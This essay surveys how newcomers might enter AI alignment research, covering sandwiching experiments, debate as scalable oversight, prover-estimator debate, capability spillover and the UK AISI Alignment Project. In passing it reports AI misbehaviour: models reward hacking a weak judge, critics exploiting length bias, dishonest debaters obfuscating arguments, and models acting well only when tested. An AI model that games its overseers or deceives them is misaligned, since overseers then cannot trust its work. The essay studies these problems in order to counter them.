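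A person can check a summary of a short post by reading the post. If the model summarises ten thousand pages, or writes code that the person can't read, training rewards whatever looks right. Several proposals for scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision reliable when people can't check the work directly, use the same components as ordinary feedback training. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined OpenAI in 2017 planning to start with human feedback and then move on to debate between AI systems. Human feedback therefore does well on the test of leading onward, because the next obstacle is an alignment question.

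### Cotra's criteria for a project

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) turned this into a proposal for new researchers. A narrowly superhuman model is one that could outdo some group of people at a particular task. GPT-3, for instance, had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but when asked, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people with less information than the model could get the best advice it was able to give, and how they could tell they had succeeded.

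Cotra gave four rules of thumb for deciding whether a project counts, and stressed that projects could count to different degrees:

| Criterion | Reason | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Start from an existing large model and train it further | A large model is more likely to have knowledge that people can't easily draw out | Image classifiers and game-playing programs |
| Don't make the model larger | The aim is to use the abilities a model already has | Training GPT-4 |
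| Involve human judgement | If a formula or an existing dataset can define success, the task isn't hard enough to specify | Most work on self-driving cars |
| Make the model genuinely useful | If the task has no value, the alignment problem probably wasn't hard enough | Exercises of no practical value or interest |

The second criterion limits only the spillover that comes from building bigger models. The fourth requires a result that people would want to use, which is what worries critics of feedback research.

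Much of Cotra's case was about recruitment. The daily work would mostly be software engineering, managing contractors and solving practical problems, so good software engineers could retrain in 6 to 12 months, and one experienced researcher could supervise many of them. The number of projects would also grow with the industry, and they might absorb 1 or 5 per cent of all machine-learning activity. Funders could judge the results more easily than those of theoretical work. Cotra thought ordinary robustness research was less suitable for newcomers worried about catastrophe, because people enter that field for many reasons and a new researcher may struggle to find a mentor who knows which parts matter.

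Cotra also disagreed with the usual argument for working on neglected problems. When very few people work in a field, beginners have no mentors and experienced researchers have nobody to hire. The value of one more person may therefore rise as the field grows, and fall only later. This suits the designer of a bridge problem, who wants to attract many researchers.

But Cotra thought it mattered who did the research. An engineer using human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed would be doing similar technical work, but would be much less likely to keep asking whether it would help with more powerful systems. The proposed projects also weren't designed to catch a model that behaves well only during training. Cotra acknowledged this weakness and hoped researchers would encounter milder versions of such behaviour first and learn from them.

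### Putting the model in the middle

A project on scalable oversight needs a way to find out whether the overseers were right, and Cotra proposed sandwiching for this purpose. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work from the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would then assess the code.

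The project tests oversight because the experts are absent from training. If their examples or corrections get into the training data, it becomes ordinary supervised learning. A commenter on the proposal gave 80 per cent odds that nobody would find a general solution without a major conceptual advance, since business owners and lawyers have had a similar problem for centuries. An owner who doesn't understand contracts can't easily get a lawyer to write the contract they would want if they had legal training. The commenter still thought attempts would be worthwhile, because they might lead to that advance.

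Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. They gave people a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

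Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. These are the shares they got right:

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answer, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
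| Four people's combined answer, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts. They learned to cross-examine it. Some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

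The figures come from four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who did better alone than the model. They did this because the experiment required people who knew less than the model, but the exclusions also made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help. On MMLU, the four remaining people's combined answers were already as good as the model's, so as a group they weren't really weaker than the model.

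The task was also easier than real oversight because answer keys replaced the experts and participants saw the correct answer after every question. This feedback let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Participants could still be badly overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent. About 16 of those answers were wrong, when fewer than one should have been at that confidence.

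Unlike most bridge problems, sandwiching gives newcomers a score without removing the difficulty that makes the problem relevant. This works because the experts who know the answers check the result but don't help produce it. Sandwiching can't show directly what will happen when no human experts are left to do that checking. For that stage, Cotra suggested tests such as comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' advice with one trained on later price movements.

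### What debate can add

In a debate, AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge. The judge may not notice a flaw without help, but an opponent has a reason to point it out.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this during training at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They had the correct answers but, in the main comparison, used them only to measure results. When the judge saw just the solution, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to persuade the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic who argued that the solution was wrong.

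Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak over many further training steps. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

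In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short critique may leave out something the judge needs.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairs, reducing how often it approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no measurable difference in the other two. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer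 could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about human judges. In its experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong statement, left accuracy about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The debate readers started lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished less than 8 points above chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

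AI judges had mixed results in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although chance could explain that fall. These results matter because developers will want AI judges for most of the millions of outputs in a large training run, which are too many for people to judge.

Developers may also have to repeat the process, using each trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed using Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If the judge's side has rating G and the opposing side has rating H, the judge wins with probability

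p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. For debate, they estimated a 51.7 per cent chance of success when the final system was 400 points above the first judge in general ability, and a lower chance for stronger systems. The estimate extrapolates from simple debates and assumes that the debaters really do oppose each other, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but a method that fails about half the time isn't ready to supervise a dangerous system.

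These results show how much research remains for someone who starts with human feedback, and why that research is hard to separate from capability. Kenton and colleagues measured better oversight partly by a gain in mathematical accuracy. A company that already has the correct answers would do better to train on them than to use debate. But debate is meant for tasks without answer keys, such as open-ended research, where companies would also like more capable models.

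### Does training on preferences make models smarter?

Hendrycks and a co-author argued in 2022 that research on human preferences often fails the spillover test. Raters usually judge how well a model did a task, and they prefer the output of a more capable model. Training on their choices therefore rewards capability as well as alignment. Companies had collected similar judgements for years to improve translation, search and advertising. Scores on benchmarks for human preferences and scalable oversight correlate highly with general capability, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

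Hendrycks suggested training models on ethical judgements instead to improve the balance between safety and capability, because knowing that a promise matters helps less with general tasks than knowing what makes a good summary.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if modest further training or a few examples would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked. By that definition, getting GPT-3 to give health advice it was already capable of giving would fix a misalignment without adding a capability. But a test that simply asked for advice before and after training would show the same change as a large capability gain.

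Both descriptions are reasonable, so the effects matter more than the name. Drawing out medical knowledge that a model already has doesn't give it new skills, but it may attract customers and investors who pay for the next model. Hendrycks distinguishes general capability from commercial value, and thinks that making AI more marketable does much less harm than directly making it smarter. Christiano objected that people in this debate often used "capability" to mean anything that made AI more valuable in the short term. He thought useful research on robustness and honesty would also count as capability research by that definition, because unreliable answers were a major obstacle to selling AI.

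### What would have happened anyway?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. About two months later, the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Critics said that alignment researchers had helped start a race between Microsoft and Google.

Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He estimated that his own work on feedback and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Feedback training wasn't yet very important commercially, he argued, and others would have developed it once it was. A critic replied that it was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier, much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Their main disagreements were these:

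| | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | It was free and easy to use, and the public hadn't noticed earlier progress | Mostly feedback training |
| What would have happened without feedback training | Training on good example conversations would have worked about as well | The product would have been harder to control and much less attractive |
| How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

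Microsoft's chatbot, known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening users in February 2023. The critic took this as evidence for their argument, because Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney without human feedback. But Microsoft may have used poor example conversations, so the episode didn't settle the argument. A fair test would compare two products built from the same model, one trained with human feedback and the other trained just as carefully on example conversations.

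Cotra had considered this risk in 2021. Spending on AI was then about a hundred times the spending on the kind of alignment work in the proposal, so each dollar of that work would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as alignment. Cotra thought this unlikely, but admitted that exciting demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments do. ChatGPT was such a demonstration. If the critic's $10 billion estimate was right and the feedback research behind ChatGPT had cost $100 million, that research would have attracted $100 for each dollar spent.

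The argument that others would have done the research anyway also weakens the case for its benefits. If someone else would have developed feedback training two years later, the research gave alignment researchers only two extra years with the method. The critic complained that people sometimes claimed both that their work mattered for safety because nobody else would do it and that it did no harm because somebody else would. A fair comparison has to assume the same delay for the benefits and the harms.

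### Did the safety work need the method so early?

Christiano argued that feedback training was beneficial because researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have basic solutions working. Debate requires a way to learn from a judge, so it builds directly on feedback training. Researchers can also use feedback training to produce more realistic failures, such as a model that misleads its overseer, and study them before the models are dangerous. Christiano thought that avoiding the method would only hide how capable models were, leading to a more sudden jump when people found out.

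But he had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting in fairly small models, and underestimated the size they needed by about a factor of 100. People could have worked on other things first and developed feedback training later. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. The results from Elasky and colleagues are consistent with it, since the three pairs that benefited from a critic were the most capable ones. Some of the early work still taught people how to collect judgements and run the training, but it would be hard to show that gaining this experience required a head start of several years.

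### When the two tests disagree

Research on small changes to images does well on the spillover test but poorly on the test of leading onward. Learning from human feedback has the opposite results. A reason to expect this is that alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people want, which is mostly useful work. Problems close to alignment will therefore often have useful solutions.

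Hendrycks and his co-author would rule out problems that fail the spillover test. They argued that researchers could choose from more than a dozen lines of safety work with little or no spillover, and should accept capability gains only if safety progress later became impossible without them. This rule is simple to apply and doesn't require guesses about investment, but newcomers who follow it could end up working on problems that never lead them to alignment.

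Christiano preferred an exchange rate, with safety progress on one side and the cost of earlier AI on the other. Suppose that feedback research produces 10 units of safety and brings powerful AI closer by w weeks, while image research produces 1 unit and doesn't speed up AI at all. If each week costs X units of safety, feedback research is the better choice when

10 − Xw > 1, or X < 9/w

If w is 2, within Christiano's range for ChatGPT, feedback research is the better choice as long as each week reduces safety by less than 4.5 units. If w is 12, within the critic's range, it is the better choice only if each week reduces safety by less than 0.75 units. The safety units are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them. But the calculation shows that two people can value safety equally and still choose different problems because they disagree about w.

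Researchers can sometimes avoid part of the conflict. Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study problems sooner. They can do the work that current models allow and prepare experiments for later ones. They can also study a method without publicising it as a product. Christiano gave the example of Anthropic, which trained a similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without creating much excitement.

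Someone choosing a problem today also faces a different tradeoff from the one Christiano faced in 2017. Companies already use feedback training widely, so a student who applies the standard method to a finished model teaches them almost nothing. New methods for judging work without an answer key could still teach them a lot. An organiser of a sandwiching contest could keep the model fixed and score teams on how many of its wrong answers they catch, rather than on building a better model. Companies could still use the winning method to train better models, but the contestants would be working on when to trust a system that knows more than they do, and they could start with an existing model.

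## Problems written for outsiders: do newcomers reach the harder questions?

Sandwiching and debate experiments mostly suit people who already work with language models. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project to recruit people from far outside that group. The fund invites complexity theorists, economists, statisticians and others to work on alignment problems stated in the terms of their own fields.

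### What the fund asks for

The fund aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these two goals into questions for separate disciplines, including complexity theory, information theory, game theory, learning theory and benchmark design. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. This is a sensible way to find neglected problems that suit newcomers' existing skills. But AISI also advises readers to go straight to their own field instead of reading the whole list, so a specialist may never see how a question fits with the rest.

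UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for the first stage:

- The proposal is relevant to the fund's goals.
- It is feasible within its time and budget.
- It is innovative and goes beyond incremental improvements.
- It is actionable, with clear outputs and a way for others to use them.
- The team is likely to deliver, judging by its expertise and record.

Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel that didn't include the sponsor assessed the revised proposals. AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" alignment, but it asked for up to five pieces of earlier relevant work. The fund therefore suits an established researcher from another field better than a student.

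These criteria cover relevance, but not whether the work would make AI more capable or what the researchers will do when the grant ends. At least one award carries a real risk of spillover into capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict and steer what a model learns. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Efficiency gains are a warning sign of spillover in Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. The project may still be worth funding, but the five criteria don't require reviewers to weigh the faster training against the gain in safety.

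The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026). AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also receive computing resources and regular advice from an alignment researcher.

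Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian awards of $165,000 for a year, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen has announced a two-year grant that pays for five full-time researchers. The awards cover a wide range of subjects:

| Field | Researchers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | How do rules, incentives and an AI system's memory affect its behaviour? |
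| Statistics | Bei Jiang | How can testers estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect? |
| Physics | Yonatan Kahn | Can simulated particle-physics data show what a model has really learned? |
| Machine learning | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Can models tell when people are testing them? |

It is too early to judge the research, because the grants last a year or two. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* listed the awards in February 2026 but had no post on the projects' results by late October. AISI had planned to open another round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants.

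### One problem for a complexity theorist

Complexity theorists study how much computing different problems require. They have long worked on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Debate has much the same structure, so a complexity theorist can start on it without having trained a language model.

Researchers found the main obstacle in experiments with people. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist until 2026, described them in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. When the dishonest debater found a trick that worked, Barnes changed the rules to prevent it. Eventually she reached one she couldn't prevent, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gave an argument so complicated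 that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which sounded weak.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the rules of the debate game. A prover breaks its argument into steps, and an estimator gives each step a probability of being right. The prover then picks a step whose probability it disputes, and they repeat the process on that step until they reach something a person can check.

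The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 50 steps and the estimator suspects that about one in 50 is wrong. It can give every step a probability of 98 per cent. If mistakes in different steps are unrelated, the chance that the whole argument is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the argument fails to convince. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is either can't reliably pick out an estimate that is wrong.

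But this arithmetic is fragile. If the estimator had said 99 per cent for each step, the answer would have been 0.61. The proof that honesty wins therefore covers only stable arguments, meaning those where slightly wrong estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument can be stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose there are five, each with a 90 per cent chance of pointing the right way, and the judge goes with the majority. The judge will be right 99.1 per cent of the time, and still right 98.9 per cent of the time if the true figure for each piece is 89 per cent.

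One problem in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is to find a way to turn unstable arguments into stable ones. Theorists have proved a similar result for computers. A machine built from unreliable parts can still compute reliably if it repeats and checks its work, provided the parts fail rarely enough. AISI wants related theorems for arguments in ordinary language.

A newcomer would need to know about interactive proofs and error correction, as many theorists already do, and learn the exact definition of stability and why obfuscated arguments made it necessary. A solution would show that, for some defined class of fragile arguments, an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. It wouldn't show that real models learn to debate this way. Irving said current models can manage only a couple of rounds of argument before their accuracy drops sharply.

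The result would support one step of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Its argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, a system that is good at debate is mostly honest, the system will stay honest in use, and the company can tolerate some errors. A theorem about stability would support the second claim. The first needs evidence from training. UK AISI expects to combine proofs with tests of models' behaviour and internals.

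Even a complete proof would leave gaps in the second claim. Irving has written that people may make systematic errors as judges, and that a system can exploit choices the reward leaves open. For example, a model asked for research advice might choose whichever of several equally good answers helps it do harm later. The fourth claim also limits what debate can cover, because Irving's guarantees apply to settings where no single failure is catastrophic. Redwood's violent-story filter was practice for settings where even one failure is unacceptable.

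This problem leads newcomers to a harder question, because a theorist who works on stability for long enough will have to ask when people can trust reasons that an AI system has chosen for them. Error correction usually assumes that parts fail independently, but an AI system could offer five pieces of evidence that all come from the same faulty source. The majority would then be right only 90 per cent of the time, while the judge believed it was right 99 per cent of the time. AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate problem, and notes that human judges tend to share biases.

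Other questions on the same page don't lead to harder ones. One is whether the estimator needs as much computation as the current proof allows. A theorist could lower that bound by some factor, publish the result and return to other work without thinking about alignment again.

### Looking under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that he thought people were gathering around problems on which they could make visible progress instead of the hard ones. He opened with an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead".

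The designer of a bridge problem deliberately looks under the streetlight, choosing a problem that newcomers already know how to work on. If Wentworth is right, a successful bridge problem could make matters worse by drawing in hundreds of people who then decide what the field counts as good work.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been more specific about what people were avoiding. In July 2022 he argued that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour won't. He compared this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

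Soares illustrated how far researchers are from solving this with the example of building an AI system that turns as much matter as possible into diamond and keeps doing so after its abilities take off. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but Soares thought nobody had any idea how to keep a system aimed at making it. A proposal to make AI systems truthful therefore assumes a solution to the diamond problem and adds a goal that is much harder to define. He concluded that most of the field was assuming the hard problem away or trying to get around it. He thought interpretability researchers had set themselves achievable targets and could keep meeting them without ever reaching the ambitious ones.

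Soares's objection applies to the debate problem too. Someone had suggested to him that a perfect measure of good outcomes would be enough, because training on it would make a system both capable and aligned. He replied that much of a system's later ability may not come from training, just as people get most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks. If so, a theorem showing that debate rewards honesty would not solve his problem. The theorem concerns the second claim in AISI's safety case, while Soares doubts the third, that the system will stay honest.

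Soares said that solving his hard problem was necessary but not sufficient. He endorsed work on other real problems and praised everyone whose plan he criticised, but complained that so few people were working on his.

One reply is that researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and many doubt that AI abilities will take off in the way Soares expects. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant to the Alignment Project. It said that its current methods may stop working as models grow and that nobody knows which approaches will last, so it wants outsiders to try different ones. Funding a range of approaches answers the objection only if some of the money goes to work where progress is hard to see. AISI invites "moonshots" on entirely different ways to build safe AI on its complexity page, but such a proposal would have trouble meeting the criteria, which include a realistic budget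 and tangible outputs.

Another reply is that early, measurable work builds skills and tools, and sometimes uncovers the harder problem. Barnes's experiments, which were quick and had a clear winner in each round, revealed an obstacle that then became a precise question in complexity theory. That is better evidence than a general promise that experience will be useful later. However, Barnes and Irving were already asking whether debate would work for systems more capable than people. A team that only wanted its judges to score better might have banned long arguments and moved on.

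The reply ends with Cotra's point that a very small field is hard to join and hard to hire from. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, reported in its founding announcement that a shortage of experienced researchers was limiting how much of the available money could be spent. Newcomers could relieve that shortage in a few years, but only if somebody trains them after their first project.

Image robustness is a warning. It produced many skilled people and good software, but researchers still wrote thousands of papers within the small-change rule. The reply is much stronger for problems like stability, where anyone who persists reaches a question about trusting AI systems, than for problems that lead to another benchmark.

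### AI systems can work on these problems too

Several members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project left in 2026 to found Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to neural networks. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AISI team had bet on field building, and that Resolution would be "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do alignment research, and it favours theory partly because a program can check a proof. It later announced a grant of up to $160 million, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

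Precise questions with easily checked answers suit newcomers, but they suit AI systems for the same reason. Resolution notes that AI has already settled a well-known open problem in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. A theorist who spends a year tightening a bound by some factor may find that a model can do it in a day. According to Resolution, the best human researchers are still better at deciding which theorems are worth proving and which definitions to use. That favours the more open-ended questions on AISI's list, such as whether stability is the right notion. These are harder to start on, but unlike the precise questions, they require a newcomer to understand what the mathematics is for.

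Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire or develop people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may leave them with fewer opportunities. It would like other organisations to create positions like postdocs, and its grant includes a small budget for funding outside work. The Alignment Project promised its researchers regular advice from experts, but some of those experts have left while the grants are still running.

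### Known careers and missing comparisons

Some people have moved from adversarial robustness toward alignment. Andriushchenko helped create RobustBench, the public ranking of image defences, and now has an Alignment Project grant to study whether models can tell when people are testing them, since a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 post on adversarial examples, co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, as Brooks reports. Zico Kolter, who worked on provable defences for image classifiers, is one of UK AISI's expert advisers on the Alignment Project.

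People have also come to alignment from more distant fields. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it. But he did so before the Alignment Project existed, which shows that a mathematician can start working on alignment without a list of problems written for mathematicians.

These careers show that the move is possible, but not that adversarial examples caused it, because a search for people who moved leaves out everyone who didn't. It would leave out Goodfellow, for example, who later worked on software that simulates fusion reactors. There are so many papers on adversarial examples that a handful of careers gives almost no evidence of what most of the researchers who wrote them did next.

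Some researchers may also have been interested in AI safety before they worked on these problems. Hendrycks worked on robustness for years and then founded an AI safety organisation, but he has credited a careers programme with first directing him toward AI safety. For someone like him, robustness was a way to act on an existing concern. Money and attention have also shifted toward AI safety since 2022, so researchers in many parts of machine learning would probably have moved toward it anyway.

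Suppose that 12 per cent of the people who published on image robustness in 2018 now work on alignment, compared with 10 per cent of those who published on a similar topic with no link to safety, such as detecting objects in photographs. Working on robustness would then account for at most 2 of those 12 percentage points, and perhaps for none if the robustness researchers were more worried about AI to begin with.

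Follow-ups by training programmes have the same weakness. MATS, which pairs newcomers with alignment researchers for a few months, has reported that most of its alumni go on to work in AI safety. But people apply because they already want to work in the field, and MATS admits the applicants it considers most promising. It would be better to compare alumni with applicants who only just missed a place.

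AISI is in a good position to make such a comparison, because 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals didn't receive funding. Those teams had similar ambitions to the funded teams and had done the same four weeks of preparation. AISI also asked applicants for their career histories and earlier work, so it could tell which of them were new to alignment. Its guidance requires a final report on each project's findings and outputs, but doesn't mention what the researchers do afterwards.

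The follow-up would have to wait until well after the grants end, since a funded team is working on alignment by definition. It could detect only a large effect, because if half of each group would have stayed in alignment anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. The unfunded teams might also find money elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between the groups. And the comparison would measure the effect of receiving a grant, including the money and advice, rather than of working on a particular problem.

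An organiser could measure this by recruiting students willing to work on either of two problems and assigning the problems by lottery. Half might work on image defences and half on debate, with the same pay and equally good mentors. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 per cent of students working on alignment three years later, the organiser would need about 300 students in each group. Few programmes are that large, but several could pool their results.

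To check whether newcomers reach the harder questions, the organiser could ask each former student for their most recent research proposal. Reviewers who didn't know which problem the student had started on would judge whether the proposal addressed how to oversee or control systems more capable than people. Job titles would be a poor measure, because someone can spend years at a safety organisation improving the same benchmark.
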